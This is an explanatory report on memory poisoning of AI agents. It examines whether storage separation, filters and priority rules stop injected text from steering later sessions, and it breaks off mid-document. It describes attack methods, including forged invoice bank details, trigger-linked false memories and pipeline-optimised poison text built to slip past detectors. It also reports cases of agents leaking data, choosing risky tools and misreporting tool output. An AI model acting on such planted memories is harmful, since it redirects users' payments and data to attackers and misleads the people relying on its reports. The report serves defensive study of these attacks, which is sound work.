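# Does separating trusted from untrusted memory stop injected instructions from shaping an AI agent's plans?

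## How does untrusted text enter an agent's memory and affect later tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, makes a plan, calls software tools such as an email client or a payment service, reads the results and continues until it finishes. A language model doesn't by itself keep anything between conversations, so developers give agents persistent memory, which stores content from one session for use in later ones. Some of that content comes from the user, and the rest comes from web pages, emails and tool results, which anyone may have written. Memory poisoning is an attack in which an outsider gets text into this memory so that it affects later tasks. An obvious defence is to separate what outsiders wrote from what the agent trusts. Whether that works depends a good deal on what counts as separation and on how text gets into memory.

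### The loop and the store

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that puts together the text the model reads, carries out its tool calls and manages its memory. The planner is whatever decides which tools to call and in what order, which in most agents is the model.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduce the cycle to two formulas. Before session t, the harness searches the memory left over from the previous session, Mₜ₋₁, for entries relevant to the user's request xₜ:

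cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The retrieved entries cₜ go in front of the request, and the agent does the task. That leaves a record τₜ of the whole session, which the memory system uses to update the store:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here ρ is any search method, and U is anything the system does when it writes to memory, such as extracting facts or merging old notes with new ones. This matters for security because τₜ contains the tool results. If the agent read a stranger's email during the session, that email is part of the input to U.

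Agents store several kinds of memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory into facts (a user's preferences, a company's policies), experience (what the agent did on past tasks and how it turned out) and procedures (steps the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up). They rate procedures the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does. Many products also save summaries of past conversations, and others rely on instruction files. OpenClaw, a widely copied personal agent, keeps editable text files with names like AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes how the harness reloads these files at startup and puts them ahead of the user's instruction. Because this design has no search step, a bad line in a file reaches the model every time, whereas a bad entry in a searchable store has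 to match a later request before it can have any effect.

Dash and colleagues identify four ways outside content can enter an agent's memory. The content may contain an instruction to save something, which the agent follows. This is the only route that requires anything resembling a command. An agent with a standing policy of saving anything useful may also judge that the content qualifies. When a conversation ends or grows too long, the model may compress it and keep the content in the compressed version. Finally, the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that still includes the attacker's step.

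### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model can usually tell its user's request from the text of an email, but not always. It takes in the system prompt, the user's message, the retrieved notes and the email as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The harness can insert markers to show where a tool result begins and ends, and developers can train the model to respect them. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model tend to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Dash and colleagues add that when several sources share one context, the model cannot reliably work out which of them a given statement came from.

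Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content the agent reads, which the model then follows as if its user had written it. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, describe the agent as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by an outsider who has none. If the user has given the agent access to a bank account, an attacker may only need to send an email to exploit that access.

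An injected instruction ordinarily stops having an effect when the conversation ends, as the security analyst David Kasabji explained to O'Flaherty (2026) in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. If the agent saves the text to memory, it can also affect later conversations. By then its source may be harder to recognize. A claim that arrived in an email may look like one of the agent's own notes when the agent reads it three weeks later.

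### A forged invoice

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its bills, and one of its suppliers is Northfield Paper. In March an attacker emails the firm a fake Northfield invoice. In one line, the attacker writes that Northfield has changed banks and gives the account to use for all future payments.

The user asks the agent to go through the week's invoices, and the agent reads the forged one. Even if nobody pays it, the model summarises the conversation for memory when the session ends, and the summary includes a note that Northfield has new bank details, with the account number. This is sensible for a bookkeeper's assistant to record, but the note leaves out that the only evidence was an attachment from an unknown sender.

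In April a genuine Northfield invoice arrives and the user tells the agent to pay it. The harness searches memory for Northfield, finds the note and places it in front of the request. The planner takes the amount from the invoice and the account number from the note, then calls the payment tool. The money goes to the attacker, who has done nothing since March. April's emails contain no injected instructions, so scanning them would not reveal the attack.

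The agent then writes up what it did in April, so memory holds a second entry, a record of a successful payment to the forged account. Yang and colleagues separately track persistence, in which the original entry comes back in a later session, and propagation, in which later writes create new entries that carry the poisoned content. If a user finds and deletes the March note, the April entry may still be in memory.

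*A2AS* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't involve memory, in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. Yang and colleagues describe an attack through memory, in which one email becomes a stored "preference" for forwarding outgoing invoices to an outsider. Without memory, the attacker might get one invoice, but an agent that has stored the preference applies it to all later ones.

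Injected instructions can also enter memory through session summaries on a commercial platform. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can save a summary of each session and insert it into the system instructions of later ones. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a test in which a web page planted instructions in that summary. A test travel chatbot then leaked the user's conversation history in later sessions. The testers had left Amazon's optional guardrails off, and Amazon replied that turning on the guardrail for prompt attacks gives effective protection.

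In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent agents a single email and counted the attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not mention it in its reply and later acted on it. Over 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Sonnet 4.6.

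Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, got very different numbers. They measured planting and triggering as separate stages:

attack success rate = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant)

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. In the long-term memory tests, GPT-5.4 stored the planted text in only 8.3% of cases, while the open-weight model Qwen3-235B stored it in 66.7%. The gap between 8.3% and 87.5% for the same model probably has a lot to do with how much effort went into the attacks. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning against a replica agent to train a separate model to write their emails, whereas Xu and colleagues wrote a fixed set of attacks. The harnesses and tasks differed too. Either way, a low rate against a fixed set of attacks is not very reassuring.

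For four of the five models that Xu and colleagues tested, once injected text was in memory, the agent acted on it at least 66% of the time, and the effect did not fade over five later sessions. This is expected, because the memory file stays the same and each new session starts from nearly the same input. Piet and colleagues saw planted memories take effect even after 100 harmless sessions in between.

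### Cases in real products

In May 2024, the researcher behind the security blog Embrace The Red reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, the researcher followed up by showing that a planted memory could make the macOS app send everything the user typed to an outside server, in every new chat. OpenAI shipped a fix in September 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* notes that the fix closed the route by which data left the app, but websites could still write memories.

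OpenAI later tried something closer to separation by preventing a chat from using memory after it had used connectors, which link ChatGPT to services like Gmail. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, showed that a chat could still read memory first and use connectors afterwards. Instructions in a file that the user shared could also still change memory. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

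Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were using the technique for marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts worked, but says results varied by assistant and over time. Clicking the button opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the company's text arrives as user input, which complicates any defense based on where text came from.

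Coding agents' memory can also be poisoned. In April 2026, Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, described to Help Net Security a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that one poisoned entry could spread across sessions and users (*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, 2026). Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the part of the context with the most authority over the model. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. The change gives the stored text less authority but does not by itself keep it away from the planner.

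### Integrity, provenance and noninterference

In computer security, integrity means that data and behaviour change only in ways that someone with the authority to change them has approved. The Northfield note breaks the integrity of the firm's memory even if it never leads to a payment. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) treats memory poisoning as a case for information flow control, in which the system tracks where data came from and restricts what it may affect. This approach goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976.

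To do that it needs provenance labels, which are records, kept by the harness, of where each entry came from and how far to trust it. The label on the Northfield note might read "email attachment, unknown sender, not confirmed by the user". The security company Forcepoint has similarly proposed storing each memory with its source, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026). A label has no effect unless software checks it. The harness must also prevent attackers from writing or changing labels, since an email can contain the words "confirmed by the user".

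Noninterference is the property that changing the untrusted input leaves the protected behaviour unchanged. The way to picture it is as two runs of the same agent. Both have the same user requests, the same system prompt and the same trusted memory, which together make up T. They differ only in the untrusted content: u in one run and u′ in the other. Let B be the behaviour one wants to protect. Noninterference holds if

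B(T, u) = B(T, u′) for every T, u and u′.

Language models choose words partly at random, so in practice one either uses the same random choices in both runs or requires each behaviour to be equally likely in both.

In the invoice case, let u be March's inbox with the real Northfield details and u′ the same inbox with the forged ones. In April the agent pays a different account in each run, so noninterference fails for the payment. But if B covers only which tools the agent calls and in what order, this pair of runs shows no interference with the plan, because both runs look up an invoice and then make a payment, even though the second pays the forged account. A claim of noninterference therefore means little without a definition of B. The claim also covers every possible pair of inputs, so one pair that produces different results in B refutes it, and even a thousand matching pairs would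 support it without proving it.

The definition covers false facts that change the agent's behaviour as well as hidden commands. This scope suits the problem because the most damaging line in memory may be a plain statement about a bank account.

### What "separation" can mean

People use the word for at least three different arrangements, and they protect against different things.

Storage separation puts trusted and untrusted entries in different stores, but the planner can read both. The Northfield note would go in the untrusted store, perhaps labeled as untrusted. The harness would still retrieve it in April, and the planner would read it in the same stream of tokens as everything else.

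A second approach limits what the agent can save or do, rather than what the planner can read. The harness could block saving anything from a session in which the agent had read outside email, so the note would never be created. Or it could use an action gate, a check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call, to block any payment to an account the user had not approved.

Under planner isolation, the strictest form of separation, the planner never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which can read such text but cannot call tools, extracts the account number. The planner receives only a handle, an opaque reference that lets it pass the number along without seeing it. The planner can still plan to pay the invoice to the account in that handle. If the handle holds the attacker's account number and nothing else checks it, the firm pays the attacker even though the isolation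 worked as designed.

It also matters what the attacker is trying to influence. One target is the agent's choice of tools, as when a user asks for a summary and the agent sends an email or makes a payment instead. This is what people usually mean by hijacking an agent's plan. Another target is the values that go into the tools, such as the account number here, in which case the plan itself may be ordinary. The third is the answer the user reads. The companies Microsoft described wanted only a recommendation in their favour, which required no tool call. Changing an answer can also lead to a harmful action, because a user who reads that Northfield has changed banks may well tell the agent to pay the new account, and that instruction comes from the user.

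## Can filtering alone keep injected instructions out of memory?

The simplest defence is a filter that removes malicious-looking entries from the agent's memory, without separating trusted entries from untrusted ones. The filters that researchers have tested stop many attacks. They do much worse against plausible false statements than against obvious commands, and a false statement is enough for many memory poisoning attacks.

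### How filters work

A write filter checks text before the memory system saves it. A recall filter checks the entries a search returns before the harness passes them to the planner. The write filter has to assess an entry without information about the future request that will retrieve it. The recall filter can use the request in its assessment, but it has to run every time the agent looks something up.

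The filters that need the least compute are classifiers, small models trained on examples of injections and harmless text. A cruder method, the perplexity filter, measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model and discards anything too improbable. It works best on the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. Developers can also ask a general-purpose model to judge each entry, or compare entries with one another and drop any that don't match the rest. Many memory systems also extract only the facts that seem worth keeping and rewrite them. Their developers wanted efficient storage, not security, but selective extraction also removes some attacks.

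Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built a model-based filter called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness for writing and an optional screen at recall. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on its origin (o), its reliability (r), its usefulness for later tasks (u) and its type (t). An instruction gets a type score of 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. Ordinary code then computes two numbers:

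usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The harness saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the filter rejects it. But if the model classes the forged Northfield bank details from March as contact information, their vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even with a reliability score of zero, a usefulness score of 1 gives them a total of 0.6, above the 0.4 threshold, so the harness saves them.

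The strictest level deals with this by rejecting any entry that could change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting communications. That would probably block the forged details, but it might also block a genuine notice from a supplier that had changed banks.

### What existing detectors catch

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, around the four routes into memory described earlier. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to the attacker's text, and a separate model then checks whether the content reached memory. "Attack success" here means only that the content reached memory. A follow-up session tests whether the stored entry affects the agent.

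They ran the cases on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. On average, 50.46% of attacks reached memory.

| Route into memory | What the attacker supplies | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to save | A direct command | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Instruction to save | A command that waits for the user to say yes to something | 67.89% | 76.00% |
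| Session summary | The same claim, repeated | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Standing policy | A false fact | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Standing policy | A made-up record of a past success | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Reusable procedure | An extra step in a task | Not supported | 58.33% |

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry. Stored entries affected the follow-up session 64.70% of the time on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the storage rate by this later effect rate for each type of attack, then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Saving less apparently works quite well as a kind of filter, but it also means the agent remembers less.

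Dash and colleagues then tried four existing prompt-injection defences on the same attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to look for injections. It detected 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard, a trained classifier, also rarely flagged harmless text but caught only 38.33% of attacks. CommandSans caught 52.33% but also flagged 45% of the harmless examples, and DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks.

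Detection rates differ widely by type of attack, which the averages don't show. PromptArmor detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection of the second type from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help.

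MPBench used one model, and for email, Slack and web pages it gave the agent the attacker's text as a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it. Its exact rates may not carry over to real deployments. But Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with a different attack, GhostWriter, which delivers false memories through emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of the attacks reached memory and about 60% changed what the agent later did. PromptArmor, this time running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of the versions phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests, while DataFilter detected none of either kind.

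### Why a dormant entry can look like a preference

Suppose an agent's memory contains the entry "The user wants copies of all invoices sent to the outside accountant", followed by an email address. Many real users would want this, but if an attacker supplied the address, the entry is a standing instruction to leak the firm's invoices. The legitimate and malicious entries can be identical except for the address, and a filter that checks only the text cannot determine whose address it is.

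If a legitimate entry and a malicious one read the same, a filter that relies on content alone must accept both or reject both. A better model can detect subtler signs of an attack, but the malicious entry may contain none. It is malicious because of who wrote it and why, and the memory system usually hasn't kept that information.

Filtering is also harder because a stored entry does no harm until it is used, and some entries become harmful only in combination with a particular request. For example, a rule to deal with urgent-looking emails first is sensible until a phishing email arrives. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memories when they examined each one by itself. A recall filter has access to the user's request as well as the entry. In April, however, the request to pay Northfield makes the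 forged account number look relevant and doesn't help the filter find out whether Northfield has changed banks.

### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, looks at what each memory would lead the agent to do. It works at recall, in these steps:

1. The harness retrieves several memories related to the request. The experiments mostly used four.
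2. Taking each memory separately, the model explains how it connects to the request. A-MemGuard then reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, pᵢ.
3. A scoring function D measures how far each chain departs from the group, giving sᵢ = D(pᵢ, {p₁, …, pₖ}), where k is the number of memories retrieved.
4. The agent receives only the memories whose score sᵢ is at or below a threshold.

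If three memories point towards checking who sent an email and the fourth points towards doing whatever it asks, the fourth one goes.

A-MemGuard also keeps a second store for "lessons", the chains it has flagged as abnormal and saved as examples of bad reasoning. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard turns the agent's plan into a chain of the same kind and searches the lessons for anything similar. If it finds a match, it shows the agent the old mistake and has it revise the plan. This is meant to stop one bad decision from becoming the precedent for the next. The two stores don't separate trusted from untrusted content, because the planner reads both and a lesson may itself derive from an attacker's text.

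Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, but that figure is for retrieval. In one test, the attacker had placed poisoned records directly in the memory of a health-records agent running on GPT-4o-mini. A-MemGuard reduced attack success at retrieval from 100% to 2.13%, but the attack still succeeded by the end of the task 36.17% of the time, down from 100%. Across eight combinations of task, model and search method, final attack success with A-MemGuard ranged from 6.38% to 42.85%. Some of the remaining failures may be the agent's own mistakes, because in one combination attack success fell to zero at retrieval but only from 48.14% to 42.85% by the end of the task.

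Against a different attack, which poisons memory through normal-looking queries, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. A model that audited entries one at a time reduced it only to 57% and 60%, so comparing memories catches some attacks that inspecting them separately misses.

The second store affected accuracy more than security. Removing it raised final attack success on the health-record task from 36.17% to 40.63% and lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 63.83% to 38.29%. The number of memories in the comparison had a much bigger effect on attacks, which succeeded 42.13% of the time with two memories and 4.25% with eight.

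This makes sense because a vote among memories works only if most of them are accurate, and Wei and colleagues assume that they are. By the end of April, however, the Northfield account appears in both the original note and the record of a successful payment, so the two agree. If older notes with the real account outvote them, the same process would reject a genuine change of bank. Torres and colleagues go further, arguing that the method doesn't apply to memories that store facts, since a list of facts offers no comparable lines of reasoning to vote on.

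### Moving the threshold

Perhaps these filters are just badly tuned. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested this by having a model score each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varying the score at which the system blocks it. The test used three models, 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases. All the attacks disguised where their content came from, for example by getting the agent to summarise it first.| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
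|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | 27 |
| 100 | 45 | 27 |

At a threshold of 0, the system blocks everything, so no attacks succeed and nobody can use it. Allowing every legitimate action means letting through 21 of the attacks, or 25.9%. The only usable setting that keeps the attack success rate below 5% is a threshold of 5, where 3.7% of attacks succeed but the system allows only 33.3% of legitimate actions. Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 restores 14 legitimate actions and lets in 12 more attacks.

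The scores for attacks and legitimate actions overlap, so no threshold can block all the attacks and allow all the legitimate actions. Tuning can only trade one kind of error for the other. Louck proposes a competing defence, which uses labels bound to each entry's origin, and so has some interest in the judge doing badly. The percentages are also rough, because there were only 27 legitimate cases. Still, the overlap is what one would expect if many poisoned entries read like legitimate ones.

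The judge did better in a broader test by Louck that covered eight models and included blatant attacks. It reduced attack success from 31.2% to 10.6%. Each model served as its own judge, so performance varied widely, and testing one model could mislead a developer about another. With Claude Opus 4.1, no attacks succeeded and the agent did as well on its tasks as before. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing, so its filter had no effect.

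### Attacks built to get past filters

All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't react. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and keeps changing the text until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Filters are vulnerable to this because an attacker who has a copy can try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes.

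*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) targets selective extraction. The attack ties the malicious claim to a trigger phrase in one coherent statement, so the memory system is likely to keep them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, since models tend to preserve names when they rewrite text. A later request containing the trigger then retrieves the poisoned entry. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time, but it failed completely when the researchers removed the link between claim and trigger.

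MemPoison also worked against two common defences. With the strictest perplexity filter, it still succeeded 40% of the time, and the filter removed enough ordinary memories to cut accuracy on harmless questions to 71%. A looser setting restored accuracy to 85%, but the attack then succeeded 87% of the time. When another model paraphrased everything before storage, the attack succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

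Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, optimised attack text for the whole process. Text that is easy to retrieve may be less likely to be saved to memory, and the memory system may rewrite the words that would have made it easy to retrieve. Their method, PipePoison, tests candidate texts on replica agents on the attacker's computers, identifies which stage is failing and revises the text to fix it. Against agents without defences, it succeeded 67–73% of the time.

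Eight defences reduced the attack's success rate to between 41% and 66%, depending on the defence and the set-up. Perplexity filtering did very little. A-MemGuard and a GPT-5.4 detector written specifically to find memory manipulation both left the rate at 51–57%. Conflict resolution, which merges or removes memories that contradict one another, was the most effective. It left the rate at 41–48%, even though its designers meant it to improve memory quality.

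The PipePoison attacker didn't know which of these defences was in use and sent the same text regardless, so an adaptive attacker would presumably do better. AM-Sentry's strictest write filter let in an average of 15% of GhostWriter attacks on three of the four models, and adding the recall screen kept average end-to-end success below 12% on each of them. On the fourth and weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 77% and 20%. These are good results with little loss of usefulness, but Torres and colleagues note that they, too, tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence.

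### The case for filters

Even an imperfect filter makes an attacker work harder, and developers can add one to an existing agent without redesigning how it plans. Small classifiers take little compute. A judge is slower, taking about two seconds per call in Louck's measurements, although the delay may not matter when the agent is saving notes in the background. Filters also work well with other defences. A filter that stops most crude attacks leaves fewer for an action gate to catch and fewer requests for the user to approve. On Llama, AM-Sentry's recall screen made up for much of what the write filter missed.

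Models are also getting much better at resisting injection, but how well a model resists can depend on where it works and how many times the attacker can try. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests). In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

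Newer models have improved on this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on its browser agent across 129 scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. ClawSouls' blog post *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate falls to about zero when the company combines the model's own resistance with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. His claim is about these defences together, and filtering is only one of them.

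These tests mostly concern whether an agent follows instructions in malicious text. But memory poisoning can succeed even against an agent that refuses every hidden command, because the agent might still save Northfield's supposed new account number.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a resistant model was a fairly good filter when it controlled what went into memory, but a poor one once a poisoned entry was already there. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran Hermes, and so decided what to save, the MemPoison attack succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for three other models. In a separate set-up, other software saved the entries and Opus 4.6 only answered from what it retrieved. The attack then succeeded 88% of the time.

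## What happens when the stores are separate but the planner reads both?

The harness files each entry by where it came from, so storage separation doesn't depend on spotting hostile wording, as a filter does. But the planner still reads both stores, so the defence works only if the model gives the trusted one priority. In a March 2026 experiment, separating the stores made little difference by itself. Adding a written priority rule helped a lot in some set-ups and not at all in one.

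### Attacks on the agent's choice of tools

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment. This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who measured planting and triggering. The paper studies memory control flow attacks, in which a stored entry changes which tools an agent calls in a later, harmless task, or the order in which it calls them. An attack counts as a success only if the entry gets into memory, the agent retrieves it, and the agent behaves differently.

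They took 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool came in a safe version and a risky version that did the same job, with the risk marked in the tool's description. The system prompt told the agent to prefer safe tools. The researchers then planted an entry in memory, cleared the conversation so that only memory could carry the effect over, and gave the agent an ordinary task. They did this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using five families of attack:

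| Attack family | What counts as success | Success rate without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The agent picks the risky tool over the safe one | 97.2–100% |
| Order | The agent skips or reorders a step in a required sequence | 52.8–69.4% |
| M-Scope | One entry changes tool choice across different kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| Persistence | The effect lasts through later tasks without a new injection | 100% |
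| Resistance | The agent goes back to the risky tool after the user asks for safe ones | 100% |

M-Scope, Persistence and Resistance are all extensions of the Override attack, so the five rows are less independent than they look. Order works differently. In the payment example, the agent is supposed to check the risk, verify the user, make the payment and log it, and the planted entry is a preference for a faster flow. The attack counts as successful if any step is missing or out of order.

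The researchers also ran every test with nothing planted, and again with a benign entry telling the agent to always use the safe tool. The success rate was 0% both times, so having a memory to read doesn't by itself make an agent choose risky tools. However, the agent would have used the safe tool without the benign entry, so these controls don't show whether it can tell a planted preference from a genuine one.

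The Override attack still worked 91.7% to 100% of the time on LangChain when the planted entry was hidden among 100 harmless ones. Increasing the randomness of the model's word choice made no difference.

One change that did help was summarising the planted text before saving it, as many agents do. The summaries lost some of the instructions, so fewer attacks reached memory: 23 of 36 (63.9%) for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini, and 22 of 36 (61.1%) for Claude. But every attack that reached memory still worked.

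### One store, two stores, and two stores with a rule

Xu and colleagues tested separation on the Override attack only, in three steps:

1. With one store, everything the agent remembers goes into a single searchable index.
2. With two stores, the developer's rules go into one index and the user's preferences into another. The attacker can write only to the second. The harness searches both and gives the planner what it finds.
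3. With two stores and a rule, the system prompt also states that system rules are immutable and have high priority, and that the agent must ignore any user preference that conflicts with them.

These are the attack success rates:

| Framework | Memory design | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | One store | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| LangChain | Two stores | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
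| LangChain | Two stores and a rule | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | One store | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Two stores | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Two stores and a rule | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

Each percentage is a count out of 36. Across the six combinations of model and framework, the attack succeeded 214 times out of 216 with one store, 190 times with two stores, and 86 times with two stores and the rule. Separate storage therefore stopped 24 attacks, and adding the rule stopped another 104. Of the 24, 17 were with Claude on LangChain, where successes fell from 35 to 18.

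So most of the benefit came from one instruction in the system prompt. The researchers didn't test it with a single store, so it's hard to say how much the second store contributed even with that instruction in place. One clear use of the second store is to stop an attacker who can write only preferences from rewriting the developer's rules.

The rule's effect also varied widely. With Claude, one of 36 attacks still succeeded on LangChain, but 21 did on LlamaIndex, so a developer who tested Claude only on LangChain would have greatly underestimated the risk on LlamaIndex. With Gemini on LlamaIndex, the rule stopped no attacks. The two frameworks had different tools as well as different code, and the researchers don't explain the gap.

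When the defence failed, it was usually because the model didn't follow the priority rule. The harness had retrieved both the system rule and the user preference into the planner's context, but the model treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. The two stores are separate on disk, but the planner reads their contents as passages in one text, and the model has to decide what each passage is and which takes priority. An attacker can try to influence that decision with phrases like "always" and "from now on".

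### Did the experiment separate trusted from untrusted text?

The stores separated system rules from user preferences, which isn't the same as separating what the user wrote from what outsiders wrote. In the published examples, the planted text is a message in the user's voice asking the agent to save a strong, long-term preference. Xu and colleagues include web pages and tool results among the ways an attacker might get text into memory, but a harness that sorted the example messages by origin would have labelled them "user" and stored them with the trusted entries.

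The agent's instructions also favoured the attack. The base prompt tells the agent to read its memory and follow the user's stored preference, so an agent that picks the risky tool is arguably doing what the developer asked. When the researchers removed a separate sentence that let stored preferences take priority over default guidelines, the attack still worked at least 94.4% of the time. But the published version of that test leaves the instruction to follow preferences in the base prompt.

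For these reasons, the experiment may understate how well separating memory by origin works. A harness could label the forged Northfield note as coming from an email attachment, and developers are unlikely to write a prompt telling the agent to obey email attachments.

In other ways it may be too optimistic. The attacker used fixed wording and didn't adapt it to the priority rule. The risky tools were labelled copies, so the planted text had to overcome an explicit warning, but a real attacker could request a tool that looks ordinary. The experiment also didn't measure whether the rule made the agent less useful. An agent that ignored its preference store altogether would have scored 0% but been useless as a personal assistant.

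### How well do models follow priority rules?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) helps to fill the gap by testing 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions from different sources. In some tests, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, which are much closer to the Northfield email, text inside a tool result is written to change what the agent does for its user. None of the tests involves memory carried over between sessions, but they do measure whether a model can respect the boundary between two sources when text from both is in its context.

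On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when a user challenged it, but resisted instructions in tool results only 69.6% of the time. So there is little reason to expect a model to do better when its stores are divided by origin than it did with the division used in the memory experiment.

The researchers also varied how clearly the system prompt warned the model about tool results. These are the shares of cases in which the model did not follow the injected text:

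| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok and Nova have similar results without the warning, but adding it greatly changes one model's results and barely affects the other's. The same pattern appeared in the memory experiment. A written rule can be very effective, but knowing whether it will work on a particular model requires testing that model.

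Resistance also depends on how the attacker presents the injected text. Average resistance was 75.4% when the text simply followed the real content. It fell to 64.0% when the text also acknowledged the real content, asked the model to pause its task, and used formatting to appear to come from outside the tool result. Detailed warnings narrowed this gap but did not close it.

Models resisted attempts to make them disclose information 80.3% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport a tool's output only 45.4% of the time. Misreporting could be quite serious for an agent with memory, because the agent may save the misreported result as a note for its next session.

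Opus 4.6 got its perfect score on a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. In the graphical-interface test described earlier, attackers who could keep trying usually beat this same model, so the perfect score does not show that the problem is solved.

### A priority rule only settles conflicts

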